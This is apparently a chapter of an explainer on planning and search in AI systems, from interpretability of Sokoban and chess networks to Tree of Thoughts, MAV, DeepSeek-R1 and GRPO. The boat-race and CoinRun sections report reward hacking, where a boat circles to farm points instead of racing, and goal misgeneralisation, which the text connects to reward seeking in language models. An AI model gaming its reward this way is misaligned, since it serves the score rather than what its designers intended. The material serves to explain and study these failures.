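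4. **Choose.** If two routes would send the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

The team tested this account by changing the connections. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon faded. After the team cut the connections between the two competing channels, both routes stayed active. Strengthening the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

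The correlation objection was partly right about the probes, which had given weight to some channels that varied with the plan but didn't drive it. Editing the channels directly changed the agent's own steps in 53% of cases, compared with 21% at best for the earlier probe.

In 2024 the team tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't compare alternative plans, having found no sign that it scores them side by side. The 2025 results show alternative routes competing inside the network, but the comparison is crude. The shorter route usually wins because it connects box and target sooner, not because the network has calculated each route's length.

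Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning it pursues its own objective through internal planning. The evidence for planning is strong, but the evidence for a separate objective is weaker because it depends on interpreting the numbers that mark a route as estimates of the route's value. Under that interpretation, the agent's values differ harmlessly from the training reward because they leave out the penalty for each step.

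### Lookahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, uses a network with 109 million parameters, compared with about 1.3 million for the Sokoban agent. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) turned off the engine's tree search and studied the policy network alone, which processes each position only once. Without search, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. It was trained to imitate the results of tree searches run by an earlier version, which raises the question of whether it also learned to do some of the looking ahead itself.

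The network is a transformer, the design language models use, but it keeps a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares instead of for each token. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network represents a future move, it does so on the square where the piece will land. They tested this on 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, white moves a knight to g6, black has to capture it with a pawn, and white's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, activity on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

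Their main tool was **activation patching**, which works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a slightly altered board, for example by removing one piece, so that Leela's preferred move changes but the weaker network's hardly does. Run the network on that too.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activity for one square at one layer with the activity from the altered board.
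4. See how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means the square held information the network needed. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third ply (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that played no special role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to cut the probability from 50% to 37%.

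Jenner and colleagues then tested how information about the third ply reaches the first. In a transformer like this one, attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has a table of weights that sets how much each square draws from every other. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third ply's landing square to the first's. They set the weight for that connection, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to cut a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

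Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, linking squares a knight or a rook could travel between. When the third ply was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on information about its landing square, to keep the network from computing what the rook would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the same information in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

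Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third ply from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe result alone wouldn't show that the network uses information about future moves, but together with the patching and attention experiments it makes a strong case that it does.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than "Leela plans", however. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles with one winning line. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several.

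Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth ply in Leela's network and faint traces of the seventh, which seems to be near the limit of its look-ahead. He also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. When he disturbed the network's activations on the square where the third ply of one line would land, the network often became more likely to choose the other line. This is the best evidence that the network plans by comparing alternatives.

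Cruz also found that the layer 12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, and much less in other kinds of position. It played a larger part in positions that led to checkmate. He concludes that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might do both, since it could look ahead using parts that each recognise only certain patterns.

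### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A network may look ahead and still base its choice on something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions where Leela did this. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

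The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and removing the single weight in layer 12 again made the correct move less likely. But 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The late layers emphasized protecting the king and avoiding threats more, and attacking less.

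To test whether this caution was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity in the opposite direction, so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Caution therefore helps cause the failure, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how the late layers override the earlier ones.

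Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. The training objective was therefore not at fault, since the network would have learned to play the correct move had these positions come up in training. A more likely explanation is that the network learned to prefer safe moves, which are usually good in ordinary games, and carried that habit over to unusual positions. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, its own value estimate favoured the position after the correct move over the position after the move it chose. Searching even one ply ahead with that estimate would therefore have corrected most of these choices.

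Finding a lookahead procedure inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do, because the procedure may not determine its output. The same problem arises with planning inside language models.

### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of a game agent pursuing the wrong thing. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, and OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

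The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Circling scored more points than finishing the course normally could.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a **shaping reward**, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best, but one kind, called potential-based, can't. It gives each state a score $\Phi$, such as the distance covered along the course, and pays only for changes in that score:

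$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, an agent gains 10 points for moving forward 10 metres and loses them if it drifts back, so it gains nothing from a full circle. The targets in CoastRunners, by contrast, gave points on every lap.

The boat's behaviour fitted its reward, but the reward was flawed. The same gap between a measurable score and what people want underlies reward seeking in language models.

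### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

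The agent learned to reach the end reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It picked up the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' imagined maze. Going right was probably easier to learn.

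The two failures look alike, because in both a skilled agent does something its designers didn't want, but they differ in where the mistake lies:

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What earned reward | Hitting targets | Reaching the coin |
| Was this what the designers wanted? | No | Yes |
| When the failure appeared | During training | After the coin moved |
| Reward earned while failing | High | Low |
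| Most direct remedy | A better reward | More varied training levels |

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent in a new situation gets stuck or dies. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward and that its path be more probable for a goal-seeker than for a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They calculated both probabilities for made-up paths in a small grid world. The probability of a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for a path that led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent.

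When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test levels, and more variation helped further. In the levels with a randomly placed coin, running to the end no longer earned the same reward as reaching the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

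The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The mouse kept heading for the corner when they varied the cheese's position within a small region around it, and stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large. Designers also have to notice that two features always occur together before they can separate them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy. An agent kept learning on levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and came to pursue the coin.

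The exact goal of a misgeneralising agent is harder to identify. In one maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. In another maze, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agent collected them all before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested also sometimes picked up a useless key.

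The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose the moves, and a value function, which helped to train the policy, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin. The value function gave its highest estimates at the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An agent aiming for the wall would have stopped there, but in all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. These tests concern only the behavioural objective, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that the agent represents a goal internally or plans how to reach it.

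## Chain of thought and the first tree searches over text, 2021–2024

Leela's chess network chooses a move in one pass, and it seems to look no more than about seven plies ahead. A language model has a similar limit. Its number of layers is fixed, so it does the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers found that a model can solve harder problems if it writes out its working first. They then tried searching over this written working, much as game programs search over moves.

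### Written steps as extra computation

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out intermediate results in a stretch of text called a **scratchpad** before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally answers 86. The models had up to a billion parameters and were trained on sums of up to eight digits. Even the largest failed without a scratchpad. With one, the larger models learned to add, and they kept improving with size on sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in their training.

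A scratchpad also helped a model with 137 billion parameters predict the output of computer programs. The model wrote down the value of every variable after each line of code. After training, it was right on 41.5% of simple artificial programs, compared with 20% when it answered directly. On programs written by people, the scratchpad lowered accuracy from 10% to 5% when the model had only 374 tasks to learn from, and the model needed more training examples to benefit.

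Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model makes another pass through its network for each token, and the text serves as a memory it can read on later passes. A model that writes 100 tokens before its answer gets 100 extra passes. Nye and colleagues also expected writing to reduce accumulated errors, because a number held only in the network's activations can drift.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt before the new question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt includes only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps, that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model follows the pattern of the examples. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if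 it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model answered 27 with the ordinary prompt. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems in words:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (small) | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA (large) | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
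| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers. Small models got worse with the new prompt because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. On problems that needed only one step, even the large models gained little or nothing.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the prompt worked. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation but no useful text to build on. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than the ordinary prompt. Extra computation alone therefore didn't explain the gain, at least for models not trained to use the dots, and the answer did depend on the steps written before it. When Wei and colleagues read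 50 of the large LaMDA model's correct solutions, they found sound reasoning in 48. The other two had reached the right answer by luck.

A chain of thought follows only one line of reasoning, so if its first step is wrong, the later steps usually build on the mistake.

### Voting among chains, and training on the ones that worked

The cheapest way to get alternatives is to run the model again. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same question can produce many different chains. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed sampling a number of chains and taking the most common final answer:

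$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, and the sum counts how many of the $N$ chains gave answer $y$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 chains, and that using more chains adds little.

The vote can be right even when most of the chains are wrong. If 12 of 40 chains reach the correct answer and the other 28 are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, the correct answer wins because each wrong answer gets only about three votes. But if 16 chains make the same mistake, their wrong answer wins. Voting also requires answers short enough to match exactly, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays. Because the chains don't share information, the method is closer to independent rollouts than to a tree search.

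Eric Zelikman and colleagues used the successful chains as training data. Their method, *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats a loop:

1. **Attempt.** The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each of many problems whose answers are known.
2. **Filter.** The software keeps the chains that ended in the right answer.
3. **Retry with the answer.** For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer and writes a chain that leads to it.
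4. **Train.** The model trains on both sets of chains, which makes it more likely to write similar ones, and the loop starts again.

The method doesn't require people to write example solutions, and according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from training a model 30 times larger. But the model has to be able to solve some problems at the start, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, couldn't do so even in arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem, because faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer by chance and passes the filter.

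Like AlphaGo Zero, STaR trains a network on the better part of its own output. But AlphaGo Zero's search supplied an improved target for every move, while STaR accepts or rejects a whole chain. Every step in an accepted chain therefore gets the same credit, including mistakes that did not prevent a correct answer. A later variant, V-STaR, also used the rejected chains, training a second model to tell good solutions from bad and then using that model to choose among new attempts.

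### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) brought back the search tree, drawing on Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. A "thought" corresponds to a move in a game. It has to be small enough for the model to suggest several different ones (unlike a whole book) and big enough for the model to judge whether it helps (unlike a single token). Ordinary software keeps track of the tree, while the model, GPT-4, proposes and scores the thoughts.

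The best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to combine four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic and each number exactly once. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) estimates that any four numbers allow nearly 13,000 expressions. Each thought is one equation, so a solution takes three. Here are three possible openings for 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| First equation | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
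|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

A chain of thought that opens with 4 + 9 has lost before it writes its second line. About 60% of GPT-4's chains failed this way, at the first equation. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several equations and then rates what each leaves behind as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over to steady the judgement. It makes these ratings by trying out a few quick combinations or by noticing that the numbers are too big or too small. The software keeps the best five positions, asks for next equations from each, and repeats until it has a full solution. On 100 fairly hard puzzles the results were:

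| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 position per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 positions per step | 74% |

Yao and colleagues compare 4% for a single chain with 74% for the tree search in their summary, but the two figures involve very different amounts of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 positions per puzzle for the tree search and four calls to the model for each, or some 280 short calls. The 49% reached with 100 chains is a fairer comparison, and even favors the chains, since it assumes that someone can pick out the correct one. If every chain had an independent 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would solve 98% of them, so the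 failures weren't just bad luck. GPT-4 evidently almost never solved about half the puzzles with a single chain, and the tree helped most on those.

Tree of Thoughts depended on the strength of the model running it, and with GPT-3.5 it solved only 19% of Game of 24 puzzles. With GPT-4, it filled in 60% of the words in small crosswords, compared with under 16% for a chain of thought. The figure fell to 20% when Yao and colleagues removed the ability to go back and try another word. GPT-4 also judged the partly filled crosswords, and it sometimes rejected correct ones because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", which it took for a misspelling. On GSM8K, where a single chain from GPT-4 was already right 86% of the time, a simple version of the tree raised the score only to 90%.

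### Better judges: world models, value functions and step scores

In Tree of Thoughts, the software stores the current position as text, and the language model rates it. Other researchers borrowed more from AlphaZero and MuZero, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys their systems. In RAP (2023), the language model proposes actions within a Monte Carlo tree search and also serves as the world model, predicting the situation that would follow each action and how good it would be. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, for example, it might propose moving the red block and then write out where every block now stands. The model does the work of MuZero's dynamics function, although nobody trained it specifically for that.

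When a language model evaluates its own partial solutions during a search, the search misses the errors that the model fails to recognize. TS-LLM, also from 2023, therefore trained a separate value function to estimate how well a partial solution would turn out, as AlphaZero does for a board position. Its tree search guided the model's text generation, and the best results became new training data for the model. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) trained small policy and value networks for the Game of 24 by tree search on 1,225 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a failure, and kept 137 other puzzles for testing.

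A **process reward model** scores each step of a chain of thought, while an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. In the simplest use, which needs no tree, the software samples many complete chains, scores every step with the process reward model, and picks the chain with the best combined score. If the software multiplies the scores, a chain with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets 0.15, and a chain with four scores of 0.8 gets 0.41, so the software picks the second. Multiplying makes sense for proofs because one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof. The same scores can guide a search by showing which unfinished chains are worth continuing.

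Scoring each step addresses credit assignment directly, but training then requires a source of step scores. People can mark the steps by hand, which is slow. Researchers also used tree search to score steps automatically, by continuing from a given step many times and counting how often the result was correct. This score measures whether the model tends to succeed from that point, which differs slightly from whether the step is valid, so a wrong step that the model usually corrects later will score well.

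In Go, the rules determine who won. Wei, Zhang and colleagues conclude that tree search over text works best in areas with a similarly reliable check, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests. They say it often improves on a single chain of thought by 10% to 40% in these areas.

### Schultz and colleagues: search outside the model and inside it

In December 2024, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, applied two kinds of language-model search to board games in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (ICML 2025). In **external search**, separate software runs the search and calls the model for moves and scores, as in Tree of Thoughts. In **internal search**, the model writes out the search in its own text. The team built both on the same model and tested them on chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position),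 Connect Four and Hex.

The model, called MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini language models, but it trained only on games written as text. It can't hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position, the legal moves, and an estimate of the chance of winning after each one. For chess, these estimates came from Stockfish's analysis of about 3.1 billion positions. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, $c$, and Schultz and colleagues converted this into a chance of winning:

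$$W = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a win probability of about 59%, and three pawns to about 75%. MAV learned to predict these percentages directly, so its quick estimates already reflected extensive search by another program. It wasn't simply recalling positions, though, because almost none of the positions it met between moves 20 and 50 of its test games had appeared in its training.

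The external search was an AlphaZero-style Monte Carlo tree search guided by MAV. The prior came mostly from the five moves MAV rated highest, with a twentieth of the weight spread over all legal moves so that the search could reach any of them. The score of a new position was MAV's estimate for the best move there. In chess, Chess960 and Connect Four, MAV replaced the game engine, working out what each move did to the board, whether it was legal and whether the game had ended. It updated the board correctly at least 99.6% of the time on both chess puzzles and random, unnatural positions. If its output was unreadable, that branch got a score of minus infinity and the search avoided it. For Hex, a game engine still supplied the rules, because MAV hadn't trained enough on tracking that board.

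| Simulations per move | Average time per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,923 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 40 seconds | 2,988 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 114 seconds | 3,088 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 187 seconds | 3,131 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 3,157 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 12 minutes | 3,209 | 1,602 | – | – |

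The chess column is on a scale used for chess engines. The other columns are relative to a basic tree search with random rollouts, which is set at zero. In chess, search added 286 points in total, and each doubling of the simulations from 100 upwards added about 50. In Connect Four and Hex, the version without search also used a cruder way of reading MAV's estimates, so search may not account for all of the gains.

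Schultz and colleagues describe the chess result as Grandmaster level. They warn that the ratings for the versions with search aren't accurate, because the engine scale comes from fast games and a program that searches for 12 minutes couldn't play at that speed. Stockfish at full strength, with two seconds a move, still rated about 265 points higher.

For internal search, MAV was trained further on minimax trees written out as text. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth, and in a single output the model lists candidate moves, follows each one, scores the resulting positions, passes the scores back up and names its choice. The training trees came from Stockfish and were up to three levels deep, with two to five moves at each step. In tests with up to four moves at each step and two levels of depth, playing strength rose with the size of the tree, and the model wrote a tree of the requested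 shape 99.6% of the time. In one position, it first favoured a move to d6, but after following three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

That switch and the rise in strength with larger trees both suggest that written lookahead decides the choice. The demonstration is narrow, however, because the model had learned a fixed search procedure from examples, in games where Stockfish could label every position. Games also had to stop once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly when it was winning.

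### Is reasoning search at all?

When rumours spread that an OpenAI project called Q* combined language models with search, researchers published several methods for adding MCTS to the models, but some people doubted this approach. The forum post *Reasoning is not search* objects that people don't reason that way, even in chess. Its author goes through a combination from an online game. White was about to close the line leading to its king, so black had to strike at once, which ruled out most moves. Later, black moved a rook to the one square where it would cut off white's queen from the defence. At each turn, the author looked for what the next move had to achieve, which left few moves to explore.

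A reader replied that good search programs do this too, since alpha-beta pruning with a good guess about which move to try first also leaves a small tree. The author answered that people find structure particular to a problem, sometimes structure nobody has met before, while programs prune by general rules and still examine far more positions than a person.

Schultz and colleagues don't address the post, but their results bear on this last point. Their search considered between 100 and 2,000 positions per move, and they describe the range from 100 to 1,000 as comparable to a human player's. AlphaZero and ordinary chess engines use far more. A model that evaluates positions well enough can therefore get by with a small search. That weakens the argument from sheer numbers, but MAV learned to evaluate positions from billions that Stockfish had already searched. It didn't work out a new constraint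 for the position in front of it, and the post's author thinks that ability matters for open-ended problems. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a good value function for ordinary conversation.

### What replaced these methods

The scores from this period are now out of date. PaLM's 57% on GSM8K was a record in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86% the following year with a plain chain of thought. Tree search over text also used a lot of compute for the gains it gave. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran an MCTS-based method on small Llama models with a budget of 3,000 tokens per problem. The larger model failed to finish a single candidate answer on 74% of a set of 500 harder maths problems.

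From late 2024, leading developers largely replaced the worked examples in the prompt and the software around the model with more training. They trained thinking models with reinforcement learning on whole chains of thought, a method similar to STaR's loop but on a much larger scale. These models can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again within a single chain.

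## Thinking models: reinforcement learning on whole chains of thought, 2024–2026

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a thinking model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught it to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

The gains were largest in subjects where answers are easy to check. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question test for strong high-school students, o1 got 74% of the answers right with one attempt per question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, got 9%. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. People who compared answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1 preferred the o1 answers for maths and code,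 but not for some language tasks.

OpenAI reported that accuracy rose smoothly with more training and with more time spent on each answer, the same two quantities that Jones had traded against each other in Hex. It gave no details of the algorithm and showed users only a summary of each chain of thought.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, is the cleaner experiment. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The team skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates solutions written by people, because such solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a solver needs.

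Each training step went as follows:

1. **Answer.** The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The prompt asked it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.
2. **Check.** Fixed rules scored every answer. A maths answer earned 1 if it matched the known result and 0 if it didn't, and code had to pass a set of hidden tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that used the markers correctly.
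3. **Compare.** The software compared each answer's score with the scores of the other 15 answers to the same question.
4. **Adjust.** Training made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek took its training questions from maths and programming contests, science exams and logic puzzles, including the Game of 24. It left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to check them automatically. Training ran for 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers. It took 512 graphics processors a little over eight days and would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting pretraining.

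During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers grew much longer. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found them five to seven times as often by the end of training. The word "wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one solution from partway through training, the model squared both sides of an equation twice, then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation.

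Some of the late growth in chain length came from raising a limit. At step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they report that length and accuracy both jumped as a result. They therefore slightly overstate their case when they credit the longer chains entirely to the model's own adaptation. But they did not reward length or rechecking, so the model must have learned to write longer chains because they more often ended in the right answer.

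R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a chain and was poor at open-ended writing. To make the released model, R1, the team added several stages of training on ordinary requests and on chains that people and another language model had rewritten to be more readable. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. On the 2025 exam, set after its training, it scored 75%, compared with 80% for o1. The rewriting affects how far R1's chains can be read as a record of thought. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, and Guo and colleagues warn that its vivid style mostly reflects their own design choices.

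### GRPO: marking an answer against its neighbours

The comparison in step 3 uses a method called **Group Relative Policy Optimization** (GRPO). If the 16 answers to a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If all 16 answers also earned the reward for using the markers, every score rises by 1, the mean rises by 1, and the advantages don't change.

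| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A correct answer affects training more when few others in its group are correct. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group.

Training then changes the network's weights to increase

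$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ for answers with a positive advantage, and lowering it for the others, increases the sum. The clip removes any gain from moving $\rho_i$ too far at once. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a recent copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

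Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so each token of a pointless detour in a correct chain gets +1.73 along with the rest. Training can still reinforce good habits over many answers, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Something that appears in all 16 chains gets 4 × 1.73 − 12 × 0.58, or roughly zero. If the model rechecks its arithmetic in three of the four correct chains and three of the twelve wrong ones, rechecking gets 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5. The model can therefore learn to recheck its arithmetic even though the reward rules don't include rechecking.

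GRPO also has no value function. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate how well a half-written answer will end. Guo and colleagues argue that this is very hard with long chains, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The second network also adds a lot of computation, because it is usually about as large as the model. In their test on maths problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but with careful tuning it did nearly as well. The group mean replaces only a small part of the value function. Much like a set of rollouts, it estimates the model's chance of success at the start of the answer, but not at any later point.

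### One result for thousands of choices

AlphaZero and R1-Zero both learned by trial and error from results that a program could check, but they got very different amounts of guidance from each attempt:

| | AlphaZero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | A move | A token |
| Choices before the result | About 80 in chess, 150 in Go | Often thousands |
| Alternatives examined at each choice | A tree search of 800 simulations | None |
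| Training signal | Improved move probabilities at every position, plus the winner | One advantage for the whole chain |
| Final check | The rules of the game | An answer key or a set of tests |

Because AlphaZero has a target for every position, training usually corrects a blunder even in a game AlphaZero went on to win. But if R1-Zero makes a mistake early in a chain and recovers, training makes the mistake more likely along with the recovery. In this respect R1-Zero is more like the original AlphaGo's self-play stage than AlphaZero.

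Study cards from Dwarkesh Podcast show how weak such a signal can be. In their example, two equally good Go programs play 100 games of about 300 moves, and a better move than usual decides only one of them. A learner that copies the winners' moves gets that one useful example among many thousands of useless ones. In a language model, training has to find which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, according to the podcast's page for the same episode.

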